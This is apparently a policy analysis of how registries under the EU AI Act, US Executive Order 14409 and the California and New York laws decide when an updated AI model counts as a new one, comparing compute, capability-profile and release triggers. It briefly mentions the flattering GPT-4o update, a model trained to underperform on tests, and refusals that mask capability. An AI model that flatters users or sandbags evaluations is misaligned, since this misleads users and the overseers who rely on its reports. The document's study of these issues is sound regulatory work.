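The July text dropped the test for original developers. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a comparison of the two stages by the law firm Bird & Bird, identifies the lifecycle as a new concept for original developers' modifications. The Commission had asked for comments between April 22 and May 22 and showed a draft to member states on June 30. Paragraph 23 does not mention the dropped test, but its argument that one model is difficult to separate from the next is the closest thing to an official explanation.

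That argument seems incomplete, since the Commission draws such a line for modifiers in the same document. A better reason can be inferred from what it says about them. The original developer cannot reasonably foresee the new risks when another company changes its model heavily, so someone else has to take responsibility. But a developer that changes its own model is already responsible for it and already has to assess the risks continuously, so a new entry would mostly have duplicated the paperwork.

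The growth of post-training may also have counted against the April rule. The rule was written on the assumption that pre-training dominated the total, and it would have become steadily more demanding as that stopped being true. This is speculation about motives, but either reason would explain why the Commission kept the test for modifiers.

### Three rounds of training

A one-third rule for original developers could still be a reasonable choice for another registry, but its effect would depend heavily on details that are easy to leave out, such as whether rounds of further training are counted separately or together. For example, a developer might train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then add three rounds of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, raising the total to 2.5, then 3.0, then 3.5 × 10²⁶. Each round is a quarter of the original compute, so no single round exceeds a third, but any two together make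 a half.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | New entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, one model | Same model | Same model | Same model | 0 |
| Each round alone, against the original | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Each round alone, against the latest total | 25% | 20% | 17% | 0 |
| Rounds added up, baseline resets at each new entry | 25% | 50%, new | 17% | 1 |
| Rounds added up, baseline never resets | 25% | 50%, new | 75%, new | 2 |
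| Fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ (April 2025) | New | New | New | 3 |

The developer has added the same compute in every row. A rule that applies to single training rounds is the easiest to avoid, because the company decides where one round ends. Such a rule is weaker still if it measures each round against the latest total, because the baseline then rises with every update, as it can in McKernon and colleagues' proposal.

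Adding up the rounds and resetting the baseline at each new entry seems the most sensible version. It catches slow growth without treating every round after the first crossing as a new model. If the rounds are of constant size, entries become rarer. After the second round, the baseline is 3 × 10²⁶, and the developer must add more than 10²⁶ before the next entry. Rounds three and four together add exactly 10²⁶, so round five triggers the next entry.

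For modifiers, the guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and leave open how to treat several modifications. The problem gets worse when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model further with a quarter of its original compute, and a second company then trains the result with the same amount. Neither company has reached the one-third threshold, but the final model has had 50% more training compute than the original. It is also unclear whether "the original model" for the second company is the one it started from or the first model in the chain.

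Measurement error complicates this rule. A developer could report a training round of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on an original model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and be within 30% on both figures while the true ratio was anywhere between 13% and 46%. Errors in one company's estimates would probably run in the same direction and partly cancel, but a modifier who relies on another company's figure can't count on this. A registry that used this rule would need a tighter error margin than the EU's, or would have to accept that decisions near the limit would be close to arbitrary.

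### How much ability a little compute can add

All these versions are based on the assumption that a change made with more compute is a bigger change. This is fair as a broad tendency across many models, but there is strong evidence against it for individual updates.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after the initial training: tool use, better prompts, programs that organise a model's work into steps, methods for choosing the best of several answers, and improved training data. It compares them by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark, which it calls the "compute-equivalent gain". Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. When a technique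 involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

On those figures, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could receive 1% more training, for a total of 2.02 × 10²⁶, and perform some tasks like a model trained with 10²⁷. Better prompts and tools would not change the total at all. The comparison needs caution because Davidson and colleagues drew on other people's results and ran no experiments, each gain applies to a particular kind of task, and the gains do not simply multiply when a developer combines techniques. The models were also from 2023, and developers have since built many of these improvements into ordinary training.

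Reinforcement learning for reasoning provides newer and cleaner evidence. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for R1-Zero, a model it made by applying reinforcement learning to its base model, V3. This training took about 101,000 hours of chip time, a little under 4% of the roughly 2.66 million hours used to pre-train V3. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to above 70% during the training.

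Measured in chip-hours, this change would have fallen short of a one-third threshold by a factor of almost nine. Its share in FLOP was probably even lower, because reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training. One mathematics competition is a narrow test, and it suits a method that rewards answers a computer can check. Even so, a regulator would presumably want to know about an improvement that large, especially as similar training can improve programming.

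Lawyers have seen the same thing on a smaller scale. Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed the capabilities of public models by fine-tuning them with modest data and far less than a third of the original compute. It gives no measurements, so this is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's, but it concerns the companies that the one-third rule applies to.

Some developers now use far more compute for post-training. In its July 2025 product announcement for Grok 4, xAI described the model's reinforcement learning as running "at pretraining scale", but the company gave no total in FLOP. If the description is roughly accurate, post-training alone would have used well over a third of the original compute, and an added-compute rule would have required a new entry.

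DeepSeek's and xAI's figures are stronger evidence against a compute trigger together than separately, because no single fraction would have separated important updates from unimportant ones for both companies. A regulator could respond to R1-Zero by lowering the limit to, say, 3%, but developers that use a lot of compute for post-training would then exceed it with nearly every round, including rounds that change little.

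### Distillation

Distillation allows a developer to transfer a large model's ability to a smaller one that takes much less compute to train. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses it to teach a smaller model whose own training takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When the company counts the smaller model's compute under the EU's instructions, it leaves out the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP spent on training the teacher but includes the compute used to generate private training data.

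Generating the training text with a teacher model adds fairly little compute. Producing text takes about a third as much compute per token as training on it, so a teacher with 500 billion parameters would need around 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. The smaller model's total comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, even if it can do most of what its teacher can.

The Commission can still classify such a model on its own initiative if it concludes that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But it would first have to notice the model, and the developer would not have crossed a compute threshold that it had to report.

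It is also unclear whether the small model needs its own entry. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, and it treats development downstream of a large run as part of the existing model. On that basis, a distilled model might belong to its teacher's entry and carry all the teacher's duties. But if the developer started the small model with fresh weights and gave it a substantial training run, it might equally be a separate model below the threshold. This second reading puts a much lighter burden on the developer but leaves the regulator uninformed about the model.

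Including the teacher's compute would close the gap but create a worse problem, because every tiny model that learned from a frontier model would then have a total above 10²⁶, even if it runs on a phone and can do little more than summarise messages. A company that trained on another developer's outputs also couldn't easily know how much compute went into them.

### Effective compute

In their early safety policies, developers tried to account for better algorithms by using "effective compute", roughly the training compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a developer doubles the raw compute and improves its algorithms enough to be worth another doubling, effective compute quadruples.

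Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in compute, and also every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind chose sixfold in 2024. These rules set when to retest a model and did not define what counted as a new one, but a registry could use a similar threshold to do so.

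In the example with three rounds, raw compute grows from 2 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶, a factor of 1.75. An increase of that size would not have triggered a test under Anthropic's rule. But if each round improves the model as much as a 1.6-fold increase in training compute would, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.1 over the three rounds, and the developer would have had to test again after the third.

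The drawback of effective compute is that developers can't measure it directly from their hardware. The developer has to test the model and work out how much ordinary training would have given the same score. The answer depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues found that the same technique helped greatly with some tasks and hardly at all with others. Since the developer has already measured a capability by this point, it is not obvious why a regulator would want the result converted into FLOP.

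Later policies moved in that direction. In October 2024 Anthropic tied the fourfold figure to automated tests in risk-relevant fields and measured it from the last comprehensively assessed model. It added a separate trigger for six months' accumulated progress in fine-tuning and similar methods. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its compute multiple and instead covered new frontier models, significant changes in how it deployed a model, and incremental updates or distilled models whose capabilities had grown unexpectedly. That wording addresses post-training and distillation that use little compute, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which changes are significant.

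### The case for keeping compute

The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for ability, but defends using it because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate without much trouble. Companies with no testing staff can work out whether they are near a threshold. Most will find that they are not and won't need to assess their models further.

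The strongest advantage of a compute trigger is that a developer can state a model's compute before the model exists, which is too early to test its abilities. Advance notice gives a regulator weeks or months to prepare for a release, ask about security, or arrange its own tests. Compute is also fairly hard to disguise. A company can train a model to do badly on a test, but large training runs leave traces in chip orders, electricity use and payments to data centres, which an inspector could compare with the reported figure.

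These points support using compute to trigger a model's first entry, but they are much weaker for updates. Small rounds of training leave few traces outside the company, and a developer may decide on them late. The timing advantage also shrinks, because the developer already has a working model and can test the new version against it before release.

In April 2025 the European Commission rejected benchmarks as a way of deciding which models are general-purpose because they were "still too immature" to form reliable criteria. But in July it added in a footnote that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

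## Measured capability as the trigger

A developer or regulator can test a model before and after a change and compare the results, instead of estimating compute. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) set out two ways to do this. They wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, as part of a pool of 15 outside experts who advised it on the AI Act. Their proposals are not necessarily the Commission's views.

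Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, which may or may not be the same ship after every plank has been replaced. A developer can rewrite the software that runs a model and move it to new chips without changing any of its answers, and a new registry entry would then give officials almost no useful information. The AI Act's test for changes to "high-risk" systems doesn't help much, because it partly depends on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has none. Pacchiardi and colleagues settled on behaviour as a relevant consideration, perhaps alongside others. The more an altered model's behaviour differs from the original's, the stronger the case for treating it as new.

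On this view, it does not matter whether a developer trained a new version in-house or the model kept learning from its users after release. A chatbot that stores facts about a user does not count as an altered model, because those facts only change the model's input.

### Capability profiles

A capability profile is a list of scores that places a model on several broad abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues take their abilities from a companion study on which models count as general-purpose at all. In that study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, drew up a list of 14 abilities, partly from theories of human intelligence, and cut it to four to spare developers some of the testing:

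- attention and search;
- comprehension and compositional expression, which covers understanding material and composing new material;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The scores are levels of difficulty, not percentages of correct answers. Testers label each question by how much of an ability it demands, then measure how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. If a model answers nearly everything up to level 3, about half the questions at level 4 and few at level 5, its level for that ability is around 4. If the labels are a good guide to difficulty, this result depends less on the choice of questions than an ordinary benchmark score does. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, such profiles also predict how a model will do on kinds of task not in the test.

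### Two ways to measure the distance

Once both versions have a profile, the regulator needs to turn eight numbers into one. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two main distances. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all the abilities, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall. The L-infinity distance (L∞) is the largest single change. If the original model's levels are o₁ to o₄ and the altered model's are a₁ to a₄, then:

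L1 = |a₁ − o₁| + |a₂ − o₂| + |a₃ − o₃| + |a₄ − o₄|

L∞ = the largest of these four terms

Suppose a broad update raises all four abilities by 0.3 each, and a narrow update raises one ability by 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged. The limits in the table are invented for this example.

| | Broad update | Narrow update |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| L∞ distance | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| New model if L1 must exceed 1.0? | Yes | No |
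| New model if L∞ must exceed 0.5? | No | Yes |

The two distances rank the updates in opposite orders, so the choice between them can decide which one gets a new entry.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it includes every ability and successive changes in the same direction add up. If a January update raises reasoning by 0.4 and a February update raises comprehension by 0.4, the L1 distance from the December version is 0.8. The L∞ distance is still 0.4, so a developer could improve one ability at a time for months while the measured distance from the December version stayed small.

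For a registry concerned with dangerous models, the case for L1 is weaker. None of the four abilities is hacking or biology. If a developer trains a model intensively on finding security holes, its reasoning level might rise a little and the other three might not move, so the distance would be small by either measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that profiles suit a regulator who wants to detect broad changes, but not one who cares about improvement at a few specific tasks. They mention that training a model to be expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters could change its risk class, but their study doesn't cover this. A regulator could add a cyber or biology score to the profile. L∞ would then be a sensible distance, since a large rise in that score alone would make the distance large.

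Both distances also count losses in ability. Developers often release a smaller, cheaper copy of a model by storing its weights at lower precision (quantisation) or removing some of them (pruning), and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect this to make the model worse. A compressed copy that loses 0.3 on every ability has an L1 distance of 1.2, the same as the broad update, so the limit in the table would require a new entry. A regulator could avoid many filings about weaker models by counting only gains, but it would then miss a model that had become worse at understanding instructions, which could matter if a hospital or a power company relied on it.

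### Comparing answers one by one

The other direct method ignores broad abilities and compares the two versions' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Its measure is called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for comparing pairs of models. For each question, the tester records the probability that each version assigns to every option, and not only the option it chooses. The formula is:

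CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each question, the tester multiplies the two versions' probabilities for option A, does the same for B, C and D, and adds the four products. The sum is the chance that the versions would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions.

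Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the versions give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options, it is:

p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

Suppose both versions are 80% accurate on questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both be wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, which adds 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.85, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. Most of the 85% agreement comes from both versions usually being right.

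CAPA runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the versions agree no more than unrelated models would. A score of 1 requires both versions to agree and to be certain of every answer, which makes a fixed limit hard to set. For example, a version that gives the correct option 80% on every question and splits the rest evenly among the three wrong ones has a CAPA of 0 when compared with itself, because its observed and expected agreement are both 0.653. The effect is usually milder in real models, which are sure of some answers and unsure of others. Still, a regulator should compare the new version's score with the old version's score against itself.

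Testers can avoid this problem by using only the chosen answers, and they have to when they cannot see the probabilities. Goel and colleagues found that this simpler version predicts models' later behaviour less well. They also found that a model asked to grade others favours those similar to itself, and gains less from training on a similar model's answers. These findings are good evidence that CAPA measures a real similarity between models, but they don't show that an update with a low value is dangerous.

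CAPA and the profiles can give opposite results. Two versions might each answer 80% of questions correctly at every level of difficulty but succeed on different questions, so their profiles match while CAPA is low. Or a new version might give the same answers as the old one up to level 3 but solve most level 4 questions, which the old version failed. If few of the questions are that hard, CAPA stays high even though the capability level has jumped.

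### Why profiles, and why no threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles mainly because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. Testers would need an enormous set of benchmarks to cover that range question by question, and a small set would reveal only narrow changes. Profiles also save work, since a developer could use the same test results to show whether its model is general-purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues see a use for CAPA when a regulator cares about one field and can choose the questions to suit it. That exception could cover much of the work of a registry focused on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

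They set no threshold for either method. The threshold must be above zero because a model's answers vary a little from run to run, but beyond that they regard it as a policy choice. They say a good choice would require data on how many altered models would count as new at each possible threshold, which they didn't have. This is a fair reason to leave the threshold open, but it means nobody could apply either method as published.

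### Looking for cheaper proxies

Testing every altered model may be "moderately burdensome", in the study's words, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies. A proxy is something easy to record about the change itself, such as its cost, its compute, the amount and variety of data, or the number of weights it altered. The Commission's one-third rule for other companies uses a proxy of this kind. No proxy is any good until someone has shown that it predicts changes in behaviour, and they propose a protocol for finding out:

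1. Choose one method of altering models and list the quantities that describe it.
2. Design experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Apply them to a set of models.
4. Measure how far each altered model's profile has moved from the original's.
5. If the quantities predict the movement well enough, convert the limit on profiles into a limit on the proxy.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use quantisation as their example. Researchers would store the weights of three small models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, at 8, 6 and 4 bits per number and test each copy. If 4-bit copies always moved past the limit and 6-bit copies never did, a regulator could require a new entry for 4-bit copies without testing any of them. A rule based on compute could not separate the two, because Pacchiardi and colleagues count quantisation as using almost no compute.

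The protocol would be useful for companies that adapt public models, where a few methods dominate, such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The protocol is less promising for the original developers of frontier models. Their training methods change quickly and are mostly secret, and a relationship found in a model with 7 billion weights may not hold for one a hundred times larger. Each method also needs its own proxy, since the same compute can produce very different results. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero would have looked like a minor change under a proxy calibrated on ordinary fine-tuning. It also matters whether a change adds a skill or removes one, because adding a skill is much harder.

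### Which earlier version to compare with

To measure a distance, the developer has to compare the changed model with an earlier version, the baseline. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this baseline "the original", which is clear enough when the model has changed only once. After a year of monthly updates, however, "the original" could mean last month's version, the last version with a full filing, or the first version released.

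Suppose the limit is an L1 distance of 1.0 and each monthly update raises all four abilities by 0.1. Each version is then at an L1 distance of 0.4 from the one before.

| Baseline | Months with a new entry | New entries in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | None | 0 |
| Last version with a full filing | 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 4 |
| First version, for good | Every month from 3 on | 10 |

Comparing each update with the previous version lets the model change by 4.8 over the year, nearly five times the limit, without the developer ever having to open a new entry. This could happen unintentionally if a company released small updates for ordinary commercial reasons. If each update is instead compared with the first version, even a trivial one counts as new after the third month. Comparing each update with the last version that had a full filing avoids both problems. It also suits a registry,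 because officials need to know whether the entry they hold still describes the model in use.

A registry needs a special rule for when a developer restores an earlier version of a model. If OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had been far enough from its predecessor to need an entry, the restored version would have been equally far from the update, and OpenAI would have had to open another entry for a model already on the list. A registry can prevent this by comparing a version with all the versions the developer has filed in the same line and requiring an entry only if it is far from every one of them.

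The developer also has to keep the last filed version available as a baseline. When testers introduce new questions, old scores can't be compared directly with new ones, so someone has to run the new test on that version too. Storing its weights costs little for a company of this size, but a registry would have to ask for it.

The distance between capability profiles is not enough to determine which entry a model belongs to. Two companies may have models with almost identical profiles, but a registry would still list them separately. A developer might also pre-train a new model whose profile matches its old one's. Under a profile rule, the developer would amend the old entry, even though the architecture, training data and compute listed there would all be wrong for the new model. A profile rule therefore works best for changes to a model that is already listed, with a separate trigger, such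 as a new pre-training run, for opening the first entry.

### Noise and cost

Test scores contain random error. A model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so another set of 500 similar questions could easily give 78% or 82%. If two versions answer different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.5 points. If they answer the same questions, it is often smaller, because a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other too.

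Noise inflates L1 because the formula discards the signs of the changes, so errors cannot cancel. If the error in each measured change has a standard deviation of 0.1, an unchanged model would have an average L1 of about 0.32 with four abilities and about 1.1 with all 14 on the longer list, which is above the limit of 1.0 in the examples. Cutting the list to four therefore has a statistical benefit as well as a practical one. L∞ is less sensitive to noise, averaging about 0.15 for four abilities. A regulator could estimate the noise by having the developer test the same version twice, and set the limit well above the gap between the results.

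The work involved depends mostly on which tests the developer runs. Computers can score a profile automatically, and developers run many automated tests before a release anyway, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update. Tests of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon often need specialists and can take weeks. At Anthropic's recent pace of launches, a rule that required these slow tests every time would probably delay releases. Developers would have less work if they ran the automated profile on every version and the slow tests only on versions whose scores had changed. But a model could become better at something dangerous without its automated scores changing.

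Tools complicate the testing further. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that better prompts and tools may improve a model's results but don't modify the underlying model. In the companion study, they stress that such components influence what a model can do and that assessors should look beyond the model alone. A tester can isolate the effect of training by giving both versions identical tools. But a registry office may not need to know what caused a change in results. If a developer adds a tool that lets the model operate a computer, officials will want to see the results with that tool, so each version should be tested with the tools its users have.

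Testing also cannot give the advance notice that a compute estimate can. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can predict how far a planned amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will be developed soon. A model that keeps learning from its users never has a finished version to test, and different users may have copies that have changed in different ways. Testing at fixed intervals would at least limit how old the results can get.

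### Saturated tests

Some benchmarks become too easy, which researchers call saturation. When a model already answers 97% of the questions correctly, the next version can gain at most three percentage points, however much better it is. A registry that relied on such a test would record ever smaller changes as models approached the top score, and regulators might conclude that development had slowed.

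CAPA has a different problem when models are highly accurate. If both versions are 98% accurate on four-option questions, the expected agreement is already 0.961. An observed agreement of 0.97 gives a CAPA of 0.24, and 0.98 gives 0.49, so a difference of ten questions in a thousand changes CAPA by 0.25. At 80% accuracy, the same ten questions would change it by 0.03. A regulator that kept the same CAPA limit for years would therefore get increasingly erratic results as models improved.

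Difficulty levels are a better basis because testers can add harder questions at the top of the scale without changing what the lower levels mean. However, writing those questions and labeling them correctly gets harder as models become more capable than the people writing them, and the developer has to retest the baseline version whenever questions are added.

### Changes of disposition

A model's propensities are what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that propensities, and with them the risk, can change while capabilities stay the same. The GPT-4o update that flattered users is an example, because it generally did well on tests of skill. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this for future work.

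The extension would be difficult. Questions that test skills have right answers and can be ordered from easier to harder, whereas a tendency to flatter depends on the user, the subject and the length of the conversation. Testers can make CAPA more sensitive to particular kinds of behaviour by choosing suitable questions, but its formula requires a correct option for each, and multiple-choice questions poorly imitate a long conversation with someone in distress. Testers also have to think of a disposition before they can look for it, so even with a propensity profile, OpenAI would have caught the flattery only if someone had included it in the profile.

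Dispositions can also distort capability scores. Suppose a model could solve 80% of the tasks in a cyber test but refuses half of them, so it scores about 40%. If the developer removes the refusals, the score doubles although the model has learned nothing. A registry might reasonably require a filing in that case, since users can now get twice as much help, but an entry saying that the model's ability had doubled would be misleading. Developers can separate the two effects by also testing a version without the refusals.

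### Fixed danger levels

The distance between two profiles does not show whether either version is dangerous. Developers' own safety policies instead use capability thresholds, which are fixed descriptions of what a dangerous model could do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction.

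A fixed level requires no choice of baseline, and a developer cannot avoid it by dividing the work into small steps. If the danger level is 4.0 on some scale and a model at 3.5 gains 0.1 a month, it reaches the level in the fifth month. A model that goes from 2.0 to 2.9 needs no filing, although it has changed far more. That seems right for an office concerned only with danger, but it is less suitable for a registry meant to describe what each model can do.

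However, a fixed level shares the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that a model can cross it only once. The model can then become much more dangerous without another filing until it reaches the next level, if there is one. It would make sense for a registry to require a new entry at each level and, above the lowest level, after any large change in the relevant score.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a level takes judgement, because the levels describe harm in the world and no single score corresponds to "significantly help". In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that the model did. A registry could be similarly cautious and require a filing whenever a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a level. But developers differ in how readily they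 rule this out, so two companies with similar models could reach different answers.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed shared thresholds, with companies required to show sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive level. It would base the levels on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens. Perplexity suits comparisons between newly pre-trained models because pre-training teaches models to predict text, and it does not saturate as quickly as a set of exam questions.

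Perplexity is probably a poor measure for updates. Reinforcement learning trains a model to give good answers, which is a different skill from predicting ordinary text, so a model can become much better at mathematics or hacking while its perplexity stays the same or gets worse. OpenAI's proposal concerns limits on superintelligence, not registry entries. Its other evaluations might make up for this weakness in perplexity, but it does not specify them.

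### The "covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409

The voluntary US framework relies on measured capability in cyberattacks. It is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models, and also directed them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director.

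Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, they can give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model before its wider release. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It sets no numerical threshold, for compute or anything else, that a company could check on its own.

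The criteria appear not to have been published as of early December 2026. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release the framework. On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order gives no public definition of the term. Four days later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the choice of models as an unanswered question. Officials met AI companies on December 3 to discuss a separate voluntary accord on safety controls. The deadlines in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) are for auditors, internal controls and board committees.

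Public information about the criteria comes from unnamed sources. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, as shown by benchmarks, and exempts models whose weights the public can download. Ramkumar's sources warned that developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

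If that account is accurate, the threshold depends on how capable other models are. A model could qualify in August and fall short in December with the same abilities, because competitors had overtaken it. An update that brought it level with the best models would make it qualify again. A threshold of this kind would keep the number of covered models small, but it has little to do with danger, since an attacker can do as much with a given model after a better one appears as before.

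The order does not mention updates, fine-tuning or modified versions. Its phrase "model(s) under development" could include a new version of a released model, and a threshold based on test results could apply to each version separately. But Axios quotes a description of the framework as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism", which fits less well with a monthly update to a product already on sale. The order also does not say whether a later version inherits the designation or needs a fresh test, or whether a tool that improves a released model's hacking brings that model within the scheme.

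De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, asks for rules that would fill this gap. She wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that lead to a designation, so that a developer can predict before the end of a training run whether its model will qualify. She also wants any trigger to come with a way to detect material changes from post-training. She draws on export control, where governments have long published simple limits, such as encryption key length, while keeping their own assessment methods secret.

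Some secrecy about the tests is sensible, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, making the results much less useful. This justifies hiding the questions, but not the level of ability at which a model is covered or how updates are treated. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes that the process be assessed by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. For now, a developer with an updated model has to ask the government whether the update is covered, and its competitors have no public rule for working out whether their own updates are.

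## Release as the trigger

Under a release rule, a developer must file when it makes a version of a model available to others. The developer can tell that it has released something without estimating compute or comparing test scores, and outsiders can usually see the release too. Legislators still have to decide what counts as a release and which releases are new enough to report. California and New York answer these questions in almost the same words. China's scheme, the largest of this kind, works quite differently.

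### The reports that California and New York require

Since January 1, 2026, SB 53 has required a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

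Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Every frontier developer's report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. A smaller company could therefore file a one-page report that doesn't mention danger. None of the required items identifies the earlier version that a modified model replaces, so a reader may not be able to tell how a new report relates to the last one.

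The developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety from the published report, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Developers publish these reports on their own websites, so anyone who wants a list of models has to compile it from those sites. New York could change this without a new law, because the New York State Senate's text lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements.

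"Deploy" has a broad meaning in both states. The California definitions, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, cover making a model available to a third party, even a single outside customer, for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. They exclude access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can send a version to an outside testing laboratory without publishing anything. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, has a similar definition.

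The exception for evaluation is harder to apply when the testers are ordinary users. Developers sometimes put unnamed versions of their models on LM Arena and collect users' votes before launch, which is arguably evaluation. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model and published its model card about three weeks later. SB 53 was not yet law, but under its definition the "experimental" label alone would not have excused the delay, because people were using the model for everyday work. Google could still have argued that it was mainly collecting feedback.

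### "Substantially modified"

Neither law defines this phrase, although both define "property" and "person" or "affiliate". The definition of a frontier model mentions "material modifications", but only to specify which training counts toward the compute total.

SB 53 lets developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk, and the framework must describe how the company makes that decision. New York requires the same. Two companies could therefore make identical changes to identical models, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply with the law.

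A published test constrains the company that wrote it, because New York can impose the same penalties on a large developer for breaking its own framework as for failing to publish a report. But the developer can rewrite the test, and must publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. On a literal reading, a company could loosen its test, release a version without a report the next day, and publish the looser test three weeks later. The justification would probably attract attention, which would discourage this somewhat.

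Smaller frontier developers have to report substantially modified versions but don't have to write a framework, so no one has written a test for whether their modifications are substantial. Such developers are presumably rare, because training above 10²⁶ FLOP is very expensive, but a well-funded start-up could be one.

California has no obvious way to fix this by regulation. Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to adjust some definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the amendments made to meet opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and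 "large frontier developer", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and consider whether outsiders can verify that each one applies. The review doesn't have to cover "substantially modified", although outsiders would struggle to verify whether that term applies.

New York's office has wider powers and may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued a rule defining the phrase. Such a rule could well affect reports in California too, since a company can publish one document that satisfies both states and has little reason to keep two tests.

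### What developers publish in practice

Developers' system cards now double as transparency reports. The table gives some examples from 2026.

| Release | Kind of version | Document |
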